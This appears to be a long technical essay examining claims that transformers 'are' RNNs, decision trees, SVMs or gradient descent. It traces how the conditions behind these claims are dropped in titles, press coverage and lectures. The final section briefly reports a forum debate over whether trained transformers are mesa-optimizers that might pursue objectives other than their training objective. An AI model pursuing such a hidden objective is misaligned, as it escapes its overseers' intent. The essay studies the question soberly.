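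The trees are also too large for anyone to read. A first layer with 64 filters already produces at least $2^{64}$ branches, about 18 billion billion, although some may correspond to combinations that no input produces. We can follow the path for a single input, but it only lists which units were on, which we could have found by running the network.

The first version of the paper covered piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, which are made of straight segments. By the third version, two weeks later, Aytekin had extended the claim to any activation function. But for a smoothly curved function, the tree needs infinitely many branches, and Aytekin concedes that this may not be useful. As with softmax attention and RNNs, the broader claim holds only if we allow an object of infinite size.

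*Locally Constant Networks*, by Jaakkola and Lee, proves a related equivalence, and its title names the restricted class rather than neural networks in general. Jaakkola and Lee build these networks from the slopes of a ReLU network, which are constant within each linear piece, so the new networks' outputs are constant there too. The new networks can represent exactly the same functions as "oblique" decision trees, whose questions also concern weighted sums, and $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ endpoints. Jaakkola and Lee present the construction as a compact way to obtain a tree.

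### Transformers as support vector machines

*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about where training takes the attention weights. The theorem does not show that a transformer makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups of points with the widest possible margin, though readers might expect that from the title.

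The setting is a one-layer transformer that must classify sequences. Tarzanagh and colleagues fix the final part of the network, the prediction head, and for most of the theory they assume that it is linear. In each sequence, one token is optimal in the sense that attending to it alone would give the lowest loss. If $W$ is the matrix that combines the key and query weights, and $z$ is the token that supplies the query, then token $x_t$ has the attention score $x_t^\top W z$. The associated SVM problem is to find the smallest $W$ for which

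$$(x_{\mathrm{opt}}-x_t)^\top W z\ \ge\ 1$$

for every other token $x_t$ in every training sequence. The solution separates the optimal tokens from the rest.

Softmax can put all of its weight on one token only in the limit of infinitely large score differences, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of $W$ indefinitely. Under suitable conditions, the direction of $W$ approaches that of the SVM solution as training time, rather than network width, goes to infinity. Even in that limit, the solution may be to a different SVM problem, built around tokens that are better than their neighbours but not necessarily the best overall.

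One of the paper's theorems guarantees that the SVM problem has a solution for almost all datasets if the token vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are training sequences, and at least one fewer than there are tokens in a sequence. Tarzanagh and colleagues call this condition mild, but with a million training sequences it would require vectors of at least a million dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the problem may well have a solution with fewer. Tarzanagh and colleagues also report experiments in which a more general formula correctly predicted what attention learns with nonlinear heads, a case outside their theory.

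Most of these conditions are in the abstract, including the single layer, the linear heads and the possibility of local solutions. The title also has "as" where the others have "are", and "as" is milder because it can mean a way of looking at something. Tarzanagh and colleagues present "a hierarchy of SVMs" as a perspective on multilayer transformers that their findings might inspire.

### Why "transformers are RNNs" sounds general

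Linguists call sentences like "transformers are RNNs" generics, meaning general statements about a category that don't use a word such as "all", "most" or "some". Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, points out that a generic can't be used to answer a "how many" question. The share of cases a generic covers varies with the subject. "Sound waves carry gravitational mass", a result from theoretical physics, is about all sound waves, but "Americans overestimate social class mobility" is not about all Americans. "Birds lay eggs" is true even though fewer than half of birds do.

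Generics are therefore hard to refute with a counterexample. TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* notes that people accept that lions have manes while knowing that female lions don't. Similarly, a specialist can hear "transformers are RNNs", think of softmax attention as a counterexample, and still not object. In mathematics, "squares are rectangles" covers every square, and a single exception would make it false. Papers with identity titles present theorems, so a newcomer has good reason to read the titles in this strict sense.

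Lemeire's theory helps explain the difference. He holds that "Ks are F" means that F is one of the properties that make K a useful category for a given discipline, and that what else the sentence implies depends on the discipline's aims. To researchers who want faster models, "transformers are RNNs" may mean that one can design transformers that run as RNNs. Someone who wants to know how an existing chatbot works would take it as a description of that chatbot.

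The best evidence on how readers respond to generics comes from psychology and medicine. *Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) examined the titles, abstracts and short highlights required by some journals in 1,149 psychology articles published in 2015 and 2016. It found at least one generic in 89% of the articles, with proportionally more in the shorter formats. Articles on studies with more participants were no more likely to contain generics, so authors do not seem to reserve broad wording for broad evidence.

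In three further experiments with 1,578 readers, DeJesus and colleagues found that people judged results more important when the summary was generic. One generic sentence was "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment". The more specific version began with "some people", used the past tense and ended with "under certain circumstances", so this comparison can't show which of the three changes mattered.

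Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, separated some of these effects. They showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Changing these few words had modest effects. On a five-point scale of how broadly the finding applied, past-tense versions scored 0.36 lower than generics and hedged versions 0.30 lower. Readers also found past-tense versions slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points.

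The habit also varies widely between journals that cover similar subjects. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (2024) reports generics in 76.6% of sampled *Lancet* articles but only 11.8% of those from *JAMA*. Both are general medical journals, so house style seems likely to account for much of the gap.

All of these studies concern findings about people, where the detail usually left out is the group that took part. A title that says one architecture is another usually omits which version of the architecture it means. I expect readers to overgeneralise in both cases because the omissions are similar, but the size of the effect could easily differ for theorems.

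### The case for identity titles

Identity titles are memorable, which helps people find the work again. Dao and Gu's homage to "Transformers are RNNs" suggests that they still remembered the title four years later. In UC Santa Cruz's *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings* (2019), the psychologist Maureen Callanan, one of DeJesus's co-authors, describes the challenge as reporting findings "in a way that's honest and also gets the work noticed".

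Another defence is that experts supply the missing condition themselves. Lemeire thinks generics can convey complex information concisely to people who know a field's aims and methods, though he adds that novices may misread them and experts sometimes do. Results from Peters and colleagues partly support this defence. Psychologists and biomedical researchers, whose fields the conclusions came from, rated the generics as less widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. Other people with postgraduate degrees did not differ significantly from laypeople. However, those groups were small, and the estimate for scientists from other fields was also lower, by 0.23 points. If the pattern carries over, a researcher who works on attention would easily supply "linear", but a neuroscientist or a policy analyst with a doctorate might not.

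ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, while 6% of the human participants did. People who learn about a paper from a chatbot's summary may therefore be less likely to see the condition.

A third defence is that the title can omit the condition because the abstract contains it. This is largely true of the papers above, and one experiment suggests that readers do rely on the abstract. *Do declarative titles affect readers' perceptions of research findings?* (2016) describes a randomised trial in which 144 participants read an abstract under a title that either stated the conclusion or only described the topic. The type of title had no significant effect on their confidence in the conclusion. The trial may have been too small to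 detect a modest effect, and the participants were attending lectures on evaluating evidence, which could have made them more careful than usual. They also all had the abstract in front of them, unlike someone who sees the title in a reference list.

Lemeire also argues that generics can be useful because they are vague. Physicists do not yet know exactly when sound waves carry gravitational mass, and a generic lets them agree on the general finding while they work out the details. This argument doesn't justify identity titles much, because a theorem states its conditions exactly. Katharopoulos and colleagues knew that their recurrence had a finite state only for attention with a finite feature map, and they could have indicated this by adding one word to their title to make it "Linear Transformers are RNNs".

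## In-context learning and gradient descent: what was proved and tested

Suppose a prompt gives the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and asks for the value at 3. The hidden rule is $y=2x$, so the right answer is 6. A linear model $\hat y=wx$ can learn from the two examples by gradient descent. If it starts at $w=0$ and the loss is half the average squared error, one step of size 0.2 gives

$$w=\frac{0.2}{2}\,(2\cdot 1+4\cdot 2)=1.0 .$$

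The model then predicts 3.0, which is half of the right answer.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) give weights with which a single linear attention layer also predicts 3.0, without ever storing $w$. Each token holds an input and its label, $(x_i,y_i)$, and the query token is $(3,0)$. For one-dimensional inputs the matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\w_0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

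Here $w_0$ is the starting weight, $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of examples, and $P$ multiplies the layer's output. The keys and the query are the inputs. Each value is $w_0x_i-y_i$, the starting model's error on that example.

In our prompt the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are −2 and −4. The layer adds $0.1\,(3\cdot1\cdot(-2)+3\cdot2\cdot(-4))=-3.0$ to the empty label of the query token, and reversing the sign gives the prediction. Gradient descent multiplies each label by its input, adds up the products and multiplies the total by the query, while attention multiplies each key by the query first. The results are the same because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

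The layer also reduces the labels of the two examples from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors that remain at $w=1$. A second layer with the same weights therefore raises the prediction to 4.5, as a second gradient step would, and $K$ layers carry out $K$ steps. This works exactly only if the query token does not supply a key or value of its own, which Von Oswald and colleagues describe as a minor deviation from full self-attention.

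Removing the softmax is a larger change. With the same keys, query and values, softmax attention gives 95% of the weight to the second example and predicts about 3.9. This happens to be closer to 6, but it is a weighted average of the labels 2 and 4, so it can never exceed 4. If the query were 30, the linear layer would predict 30 and softmax attention would predict 4. Scaling up the output would raise this limit but not remove it.

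The construction also depends on the length of the prompt, because $P$ contains $N$. Shen and colleagues ask how a trained model would arrive at the right $P$, and note that $P$ becomes infinite for a prompt with no examples. If we keep $P$ at 0.1 and include each example in our prompt three times, gradient descent on the average error still predicts 3.0, but the layer predicts 9.0. The construction therefore shows that suitable weights exist for linear attention on prompts of a known length.

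### What small models learn

There is good evidence that training finds these weights for one linear layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on a stream of new regression problems, mostly with ten input dimensions and ten examples each. On 10,000 further problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent, whose step size had been chosen to work best on average.

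Since a different algorithm could have produced the same predictions, the researchers also compared the weights. After correcting for one arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices closely resembled the constructed ones. A layer whose weights were the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. When the researchers widened the range of the inputs, the errors of the trained layer and gradient descent rose together.

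Ahn and colleagues showed why a single layer should end up here. Their theorem on the best weights for one linear layer, described earlier, includes a formula for the step size. If the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in all $d$ directions, the best layer takes a step of size

$$\frac{n}{n+d+1}$$

on a prompt with $n$ examples. With ten dimensions, that is 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for a thousand. The layer is more cautious when it has little data, much as a statistician would be. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 4 in another, the best steps for ten examples are 0.63 and 0.20.

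The two-layer and five-layer linear stacks that von Oswald and colleagues trained had lower losses than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. They matched a variant called GD++, which also multiplies every input by $I-\gamma XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, and this multiplication evens out the slopes. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 10 and 1, setting $\gamma=0.05$ reduces the ratio between them from 10 to about 2.8.

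Matching the five-layer stack required fitting a step size and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The simple correction that had aligned the weights of single layers no longer worked. The evidence for this stack is therefore mostly about its outputs, and it supports a family of algorithms with adjustable settings rather than one fixed algorithm. Ahn and colleagues gave GD++ some independent theoretical support when they found it at a point where the training loss is flat, though not necessarily lowest.

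Agreement with gradient descent is weaker with standard components restored. A single softmax head could not match the loss of one gradient step. Two heads did much better. One explanation is that $\exp(s)$ is roughly $1+s$ for small scores $s$, so subtracting one head from the other cancels the 1 and leaves something close to linear attention. The trained heads' weights nearly cancelled in this way. Even so, the match was less precise than for linear attention, and the two-headed layer did not easily reach the loss of gradient descent. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token, also reduced the agreement.

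Even with feedforward layers, a twelve-layer model with four linear attention heads per layer closely resembled GD++, but it had no softmax or layer normalisation. Feedforward layers also extend the theory to curved functions, because they can transform the inputs before attention fits a linear model to them.

Softmax helped with a different task, combining each input with its label. In most prompts these are separate tokens, and the model has to bring them together before it can multiply them. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train a purely linear two-layer model to do this, but succeeded after restoring softmax in the first layer. That model matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because its first layer was used for copying.

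They hypothesized that in-context learning in transformers trained on sequence prediction works by gradient descent in general, but wrote that they expected their findings on linear attention to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

### Larger models that match least squares

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that weights exist with which a standard transformer, with softmax and feedforward layers, carries out one gradient step on one example. They broke this step into simple operations, such as copying numbers between tokens and multiplying them, and showed that one transformer layer can do each. The number of layers is fixed, and each token's vector grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

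Akyürek and colleagues gave a second construction, for ridge regression, which solves for the best weights directly while penalising large ones. It needs larger vectors, but it shows that gradient descent is not the only algorithm with an existence proof. They are careful to describe their results as limits on what suffices to implement "(though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

They tested which algorithm a trained model resembles by using prompts on which the candidate algorithms give different answers. The two-example prompt from the start of this section is one such prompt.

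| Method | Fitted $w$ | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Two gradient steps of size 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary least squares | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The main model had 16 layers and was trained on regression problems with eight input dimensions. Its predictions matched least squares closely and a single gradient step much less well. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model predicted as if it were using the shortest one, which is also the conventional least-squares solution. When the labels were noisy, its predictions matched ridge regression instead. The ridge penalty that best fit those predictions was the Bayes-optimal one for that amount of noise.

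The algorithm a model most resembled also depended on its depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Because the largest models least resembled a single gradient step, "Transformers learn gradient descent" is a poor summary of these experiments.

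However, the match with least squares doesn't rule out many steps of gradient descent, which converges to the same shortest solution when it starts from zero with a suitable step size. In our prompt, it predicts 5.99 after ten steps, which is very hard to tell apart from 6 from outputs alone. A model could also reach 6 by solving the equation directly.

Akyürek and colleagues looked for evidence inside the model by training small networks, called probes, to read two quantities from its hidden states: the sum of each input times its label, which is 10 in our prompt, and the least-squares weight vector, which is 2. The probes recovered the sum from around the seventh layer and the weights from around the twelfth. They did worse on a control model that had been trained on a single fixed weight vector and so could do the task without learning from its prompts.

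This suggests that the model computes the weights in stages, but it does not identify the algorithm, because both gradient descent and ridge regression use the sum of each input times its label. Nonlinear probes also worked best, whereas both constructions store these quantities linearly. Information that a probe can read may play no part in the model's prediction, and checking that would require an intervention of the kind described earlier. The paper describes its probing evidence as preliminary.

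### Comparisons with fine-tuning

All of these models trained on regression problems. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023), Dai and colleagues turned to language models trained on ordinary text. Their theoretical argument regroups linear attention in the same way as the RNN derivation earlier:

$$\sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i=\Bigl(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Bigr)q .$$

The matrix in brackets acts like a change to the weights of a linear layer. A gradient step on such a layer also adds a sum of this form to its weights, $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is an input and $e_i$ is an error signal. Attention to the examples therefore looks like a weight update, with values in place of errors and keys in place of inputs.

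Like the RNN derivation, this is exact for any weights, including random ones, but only for linear attention. It does not imply that the values are errors on a task. Von Oswald and colleagues chose $W_V$ so that the values in their construction are errors. In a language model, the values depend on what training produced, so whether they act as errors has to be tested experimentally.

Dai and colleagues compared two ways of giving a model the same examples: putting them in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on them. They measured how closely the two resulting changes in each attention layer's output matched in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They also compared the attention scores that the model gave to the tokens of the test question under the two treatments.

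Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated these comparisons on language models with 1.3 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found two problems. The first was a normalisation step that could make unrelated changes look similar. They showed that two unrelated random changes, if they are large enough, score 0.25 instead of 0. Without the normalisation, the average score across six classification tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

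The second problem was the lack of an untrained model as a baseline. An untrained model does not learn from examples in its prompt, so it should score lower if the measure detects learning by gradient descent. On the corrected measure of attention outputs, the untrained model did as well as the trained one or better on four of five tasks. The result was less clear for changes in attention scores, where the trained model scored higher on three of the five. The largest gap was 0.31 against 0.05, on a task of rating sentiment on a five-point scale.

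Deutch and colleagues write in their introduction that scores for untrained models were "at least as good" as those for trained ones. This is broadly true of attention outputs but not of attention scores, so their refutation also drops a qualifier. The untrained baseline still removes most of the support from the attention-output comparison. It doesn't show that language models lack any form of gradient descent, because the measures assume a particular correspondence at every layer.

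The paper also points out that "gradient descent" means two different things in this literature. In the regression work, the parameters being updated are those of a small model, such as $\hat y=wx$, that the transformer represents internally, while in the fine-tuning work they are all the parameters of the transformer itself. Evidence for the first kind gives little support for the second, which would be a much more complicated calculation for a model to carry out while reading a prompt.

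There is another reason to doubt that in-context learning works like fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, what happens in layer 5 cannot depend on layer 20, because layer 20 runs later. In fine-tuning, the change to layer 5 does depend on layer 20, because the gradient passes backwards through the whole network. Deutch and colleagues tested a version of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. The average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These values are still low, and Deutch and colleagues caution that larger updates might explain part of the rise.

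### Tests on LLaMA

Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent. Hypothesis 1 is that it holds for all pretrained weights and all well-defined tasks. Hypothesis 2 is only that, for a given task, there are weights for which it holds. Under both, gradient descent may apply to the whole model or to part of it. Shen and colleagues argue that the regression papers address Hypothesis 2 and that Dai and colleagues claimed something like Hypothesis 1.

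A single model that fails on a single task is enough to refute Hypothesis 1, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too strong. Refuting it would leave open many weaker claims that are still interesting. For instance, some language models might use something like gradient descent on numerical prompts but not on questions about sentiment.

One of their arguments is that the constructed weights have far more zeros than real ones. At the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. This is good evidence that the model does not contain those exact matrices, but the construction is not unique, because the attention scores depend only on the product of the key and query matrices. For two-dimensional inputs, rotating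 the keys and queries by 45 degrees would replace the zeros in the part of each matrix that acts on the inputs with 0.71 or −0.71 and leave every score unchanged. So the lack of zeros doesn't rule out the algorithm.

They also followed GPT-J, an older language model, through part of its training. Its weights kept changing while its ability to classify news stories from examples stayed about the same. They conclude that showing the equivalence for one choice of weights is not enough, because in-context learning occurs across a whole family of weight settings.

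In their most direct test, they gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from each of four classification datasets, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the whole model in some runs and the value matrix of one layer in others. They compared the prompted and fine-tuned models on accuracy, the ten most probable next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared in both lists. The results differed clearly on all three. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the results less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

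Fine-tuning also used examples much less efficiently than prompting. With eight examples, its accuracy was 42% on news topics and 49% on film-review sentiment. With 512, it was 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer. They suggest that a prompt may help the model recognise a task it has already learned, whereas fine-tuning on a few examples tends to overfit.

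This is fairly strong evidence against an equivalence with ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against one with gradient descent in general. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, while the regression theories concern a few steps. Models fine-tuned at different learning rates and for different lengths of time often differed from each other too, so a low overlap with prompting partly reflects how much fine-tuning varies. And if a small internal model exists, it might not be in any of the layers the researchers chose. They say an exhaustive search was infeasible, and their abstract concludes that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

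### What order-sensitivity can refute

Shen and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on finding the right layer. Batch gradient descent adds up the gradients from all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But a language model's answer often changes when the examples in the prompt are reordered, so in-context learning in such a model cannot be exactly equivalent to batch gradient descent.

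The argument holds only for batch gradient descent. Online gradient descent updates the weights after each example, so the order of the examples can change the result. Suppose we change the first label in our prompt from 2 to 3, so that no line through the origin fits both examples. Online gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 then predicts 5.16 if it starts with $(1,3)$ and 5.64 if it starts with $(2,4)$. One batch step gives 3.3 in either order. Deutch and colleagues make the same objection, and add that Dai and colleagues had applied gradient descent to the examples one at a time.

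A layer-by-layer version of batch gradient descent can also become sensitive to order in an ordinary language model, because causal masking prevents the second example from affecting how the first is processed. With this mask added, two of the linear layers described above predict 5.19 for one order of the altered prompt and 5.31 for the other. Without it, they predict 4.95 for both. The masked layers no longer carry out batch gradient descent exactly, but their computation is still related to it.

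Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied across ten orderings of eight news stories. In-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one or a few examples at a time, or Adam, a common variant. This is evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to the versions they ran. But gradient descent's sensitivity to order depends heavily on the step size. In the altered prompt, reducing the step from 0.2 to 0.02 shrinks the difference between the two orders by a factor of a hundred. Showing that no online version fits would require testing a wide range of step sizes.

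### An exact identity and the experiments behind it

The tests on LLaMA-7B, GPT-J and the 1.3-billion-parameter models used older models, so they can't show how current models learn from prompts. More recent theory has covered more realistic architectures. Dherin and colleagues' 2025 identity, discussed earlier, applies to a transformer block with ordinary softmax attention. They contrast it with results that need limiting assumptions, such as linear attention or a single attention head. They list a 2025 paper by Huang, Wang and Lee, *Transformers learn to implement multi-step gradient descent with chain of thought*, among those results.

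In their main text, Dherin and colleagues report experiments on models trained on linear regression. In a ten-layer transformer, replacing the examples in the prompt with the equivalent weight changes altered the outputs by about one part in a million. This confirms that rounding errors do not build up, as the theorem leads us to hope.

Another experiment tested whether the implicit weight changes resemble fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues gave a model a growing number of examples in its prompt, calculated the equivalent weight changes, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error on new questions in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. The researchers call the model a "pretrained transformer", which a reader could easily take to mean a language model, but it was trained on regression.

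The similar fall in error shows only that prompting and fine-tuning both solve the regression problem. The implicit changes reproduce the model's output exactly, so their error is the same as that of in-context learning. The similar directions are better evidence, since the identity does not guarantee them. Comparing with an untrained model, as Deutch and colleagues did, would help show how much of the similarity comes from training.

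Dherin and colleagues also tried to remove the weight change's dependence on the query by fitting one fixed weight change to as many as 100 queries with the same examples. In a single-layer model trained on regression, fitting the fixed change to more queries made it more accurate on new ones. A fixed change is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, but it is only an approximation, and the evidence for it comes from small regression models.

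## How the gradient descent claim was repeated

Akyürek and colleagues qualify their claim several times in their abstract. They "investigate the hypothesis" that in-context learners run standard learning algorithms, prove that transformers "can implement" such algorithms for linear models, and suggest that trained models "may rediscover" them, "at least in the linear case". Their introduction limits the hypothesis to "some instances" of in-context learning. Journalists, lecturers and other researchers then had to shorten this claim when they repeated it.

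### The press coverage

Zewe (2023) covered the paper for MIT News on 7 February in *Solving a machine-learning mystery*. The caption to his lead picture carefully describes networks "similar to large language models" that are "capable of containing smaller linear models", which the networks "could train" to do a new task. He also explains that the transformer in the study "had been specifically trained for in-context learning", and that the researchers had not yet run these experiments on large language models.

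Other parts of the article are less precise. It is billed under its headline as an explanation of how "large language models like GPT-3 can learn a new task". Zewe calls the networks "massive", but the main experiments used one with 16 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, which is about 50 million weights by the usual rule of thumb. GPT-3 has hundreds of billions. After several sentences with "can", he states the possibility as a fact: "In essence, the model simulates and trains a smaller version of itself." The inner model is also a linear formula with no attention or layers, so it is not a smaller version of the transformer. Zewe places it in the transformer's "earliest layers", but according to the paper's abstract, the weights were found in "late layers".

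Akyürek encouraged the broad reading a little when he told Zewe that smaller models inside the network "could explain almost all of the learning phenomena" seen in large models, a much broader claim than "some instances". The article's most precise summary comes from an outsider, Mike Lewis of Facebook AI Research, who said that the paper used "the simplified case of linear regression" to show how models "can implement standard learning algorithms".

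Tatyana Woodall's Vice article, *Scientists Made a Mind-Bending Discovery About How AI Actually Works*, leaves out that sentence. She quotes only the end of Lewis's statement, where he calls the work a "stepping stone". But she is more explicit than Zewe about the limits of the experiments. She writes that the researchers "didn't test their theory with ChatGPT" and worked with "smaller models and simpler tasks".

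Woodall also presents the central idea as a hypothesis at first, writing that the team came "to hypothesize" that models which learn in context "actually create smaller models inside themselves". Two paragraphs later, Woodall states as fact that "these larger models do work by internally creating and training smaller, simpler language models". Woodall has also replaced "linear" with "language". The linear model in the main experiments had eight weights, one for each input dimension, while a useful language model needs millions.

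MIT News also publishes short summaries of press coverage, including one of Woodall's article. According to the summary, she writes that the study "finds" that models able to learn from a few examples "create smaller models inside themselves". Woodall actually wrote "hypothesize", and the summary omits the caveat about ChatGPT. The university's website therefore carries a stronger claim than its own news article, which is linked on the same page.

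*Models within a model*, an article from a Prague organisation that promotes AI, follows Zewe's wording closely, including the word "linear", but states possibilities as facts. Zewe wrote that the networks "are capable of containing" linear models and "could then implement" an algorithm to train them. The Prague article says the networks "deep down contain" linear models and the language model "then uses" the algorithm.

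*Models within a model* also gets the main idea backwards. Zewe describes a common view that a model "repeats patterns it has seen during training", which Akyürek set out to challenge. The article presents this view as the explanation and describes the smaller model as "previously trained", but in the research the transformer fits a new linear model to each prompt. The article then extends the idea to the image generator Midjourney, although the experiments involved no images. According to the article, Midjourney draws part of an ear by reusing a linear model that had drawn a leaf.

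None of these four accounts mentions gradient descent by name. They refer to "simple learning algorithms" or something similar, which happens to fit the paper's results better, because its largest models matched least squares more closely than they matched a gradient step.

### "Secretly" and "implicitly"

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models trained on text. When Dai and his co-authors posted the paper in December 2022, its subtitle was "Language Models Secretly Perform Gradient Descent as Meta-Optimizers". They replaced "Secretly" with "Implicitly" in the version published in July 2023.

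Both titles are still cited. The ACL Anthology, the standard index of papers in computational linguistics, lists the paper by Dai and colleagues with "Secretly" in its citation record, although the published PDF has "Implicitly". An author who copies that record will use the old title without choosing to. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) cited the paper with "secretly" in March 2023, four months before publication. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) did the same two months after publication, and *Fine-Grained Emotion Recognition via In-Context Learning* (2025) more than two years after. *A Survey on In-context Learning*, by Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), also has the old title in its reference list, even though Dai is a co-author. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses the new title.

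"Implicitly" is a modest improvement because "secretly" suggests a hidden process, whereas the derivation shows only that one can rewrite attention as a weight update that the model never makes. But both titles keep "perform", and neither mentions the condition that attention is linear. Dai and colleagues also omit this condition from the abstract, where they write that "Transformer attention has a dual form of gradient descent". They first apply it to the model itself on the paper's third page, where they remove the softmax "for ease of qualitative analysis".

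They also made a small correction in the text, changing "the only difference" between prompting and fine-tuning to "the main difference" in the published version. The difference is that prompting computes its updates in a forward pass, while fine-tuning works backwards through the network. The heading above that passage is still "Both Perform Gradient Descent".

Dai and colleagues describe their experiments as evidence "to prove" that prompting and fine-tuning "behave similarly". But the changes the two methods made to attention outputs had an average similarity of only 0.225, even in the larger of the two models tested. In that model, fine-tuning did not bring the attention scores closer to those under prompting on two of the six tasks. Prompting did correct more than 85% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected, but this measure ignores the many questions that only prompting got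 right. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model's accuracy was 92.7% with prompting and 73.9% with fine-tuning.

On 17 March 2023, a blogger summarised the paper under the headline *Large Language Models do Gradient Descent at runtime* (2023), which drops the adverb. The blogger is more careful in the post itself, quoting the paper's conclusion that it is "reasonable to regard ICL as a kind of implicit finetuning" and noting that the models were fairly small. The blogger also uses the result to argue against the view that language models only repeat what they have read, but that argument doesn't depend on gradient descent. If a model handles newly made-up examples, as the post suggests trying, it isn't repeating them from memory, whatever algorithm it uses.

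Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) reuse the earlier title's adverb as an adjective in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, which compares prompting with a reinforcement learning method that makes highly scored outputs more likely. Their abstract gives several conditions that the title omits. They prove that attention "can implement" something analogous to this method "under specific weight matrix configurations", and add that the correspondence "holds exactly only under the stated simplifying conditions".

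### A change of subject in a lecture

In *Understanding in-context learning*, a lecture for a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Iyyer (2023) quotes Akyürek and colleagues' hypothesis in full. On the next slide, Iyyer asks whether a transformer can do linear regression, and answers that Akyürek and colleagues "theoretically proved that LLMs can learn a small linear model". The following slides return to the wording "Transformers can implement". Only the sentence about the proof presents the result as one about large language models (LLMs), but Iyyer had introduced the paper by asking how "the LLM" uses the examples in its prompt. Students could easily have taken the proof as an answer to that question.

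The slide keeps the word "can", but its meaning has changed. "Transformers can" is true if some suitable set of weights exists, whereas "GPT-3 can" would be a claim about one particular set. "LLMs can" can be read either way. It is defensible if "LLM" just means a large transformer, but most people use the term for models that companies have already trained.

"Learn" is ambiguous here too, since on the slide it means fitting a linear model to the examples in a prompt rather than training.

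Shen and colleagues think that the confusion begins with the vocabulary of the research papers. Researchers use "Transformers" both for models trained on text and for models trained only on regression prompts, and "in-context learning" for what both kinds do. Shen and colleagues call this "misleading" and write the second kind of in-context learning with a hat over its abbreviation. But they also strengthen a claim when they cite it. They write that Dai and colleagues claim in-context learning "is equivalent to implicit finetuning", whereas Dai and colleagues write that it is "reasonable to understand" it that way, though the title of Dai and colleagues' paper is stronger than either wording.

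### The dispute over mesa-optimizers

An early abstract of the paper by von Oswald and colleagues stated that trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass". A later version stated that they "become mesa-optimizers", which are learned models that themselves carry out optimisation. Some AI safety researchers worry that such models might pursue a different objective from the one they were trained on. In both versions of the abstract, the phrase "at least in the domain of regression problems" qualified the explanation of how the models work.

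Readers on an online forum for AI alignment research disagreed about whether the result showed a mesa-optimizer. One accepted that the network was doing some optimisation internally, but thought that most of the worry about optimisers concerns systems that assess the real-world consequences of their actions. Another replied that this standard was too strict, because it would also exclude the gradient descent that trains ordinary networks.

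A third reader objected on different grounds. The usual definition of an optimizer requires a system to search for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. The reader distinguished a program that can follow the gradient of any loss function it is given from one that, like the constructed transformer, has the gradient step for a single loss written into it.

The prompt from the previous section, with the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, shows the difference. One step of size 0.2 from $w=0$ predicts 3.0 for an input of 3 if the loss is squared error. For average absolute error, only the sign of each example's error matters, so the step is

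$$w=\frac{0.2}{2}\,(1\cdot1+1\cdot2)=0.3,$$

and the prediction is 0.9. Nothing in the prompt can make the constructed layer switch to this second calculation. Someone would have to build a different layer, with a different step written into it.

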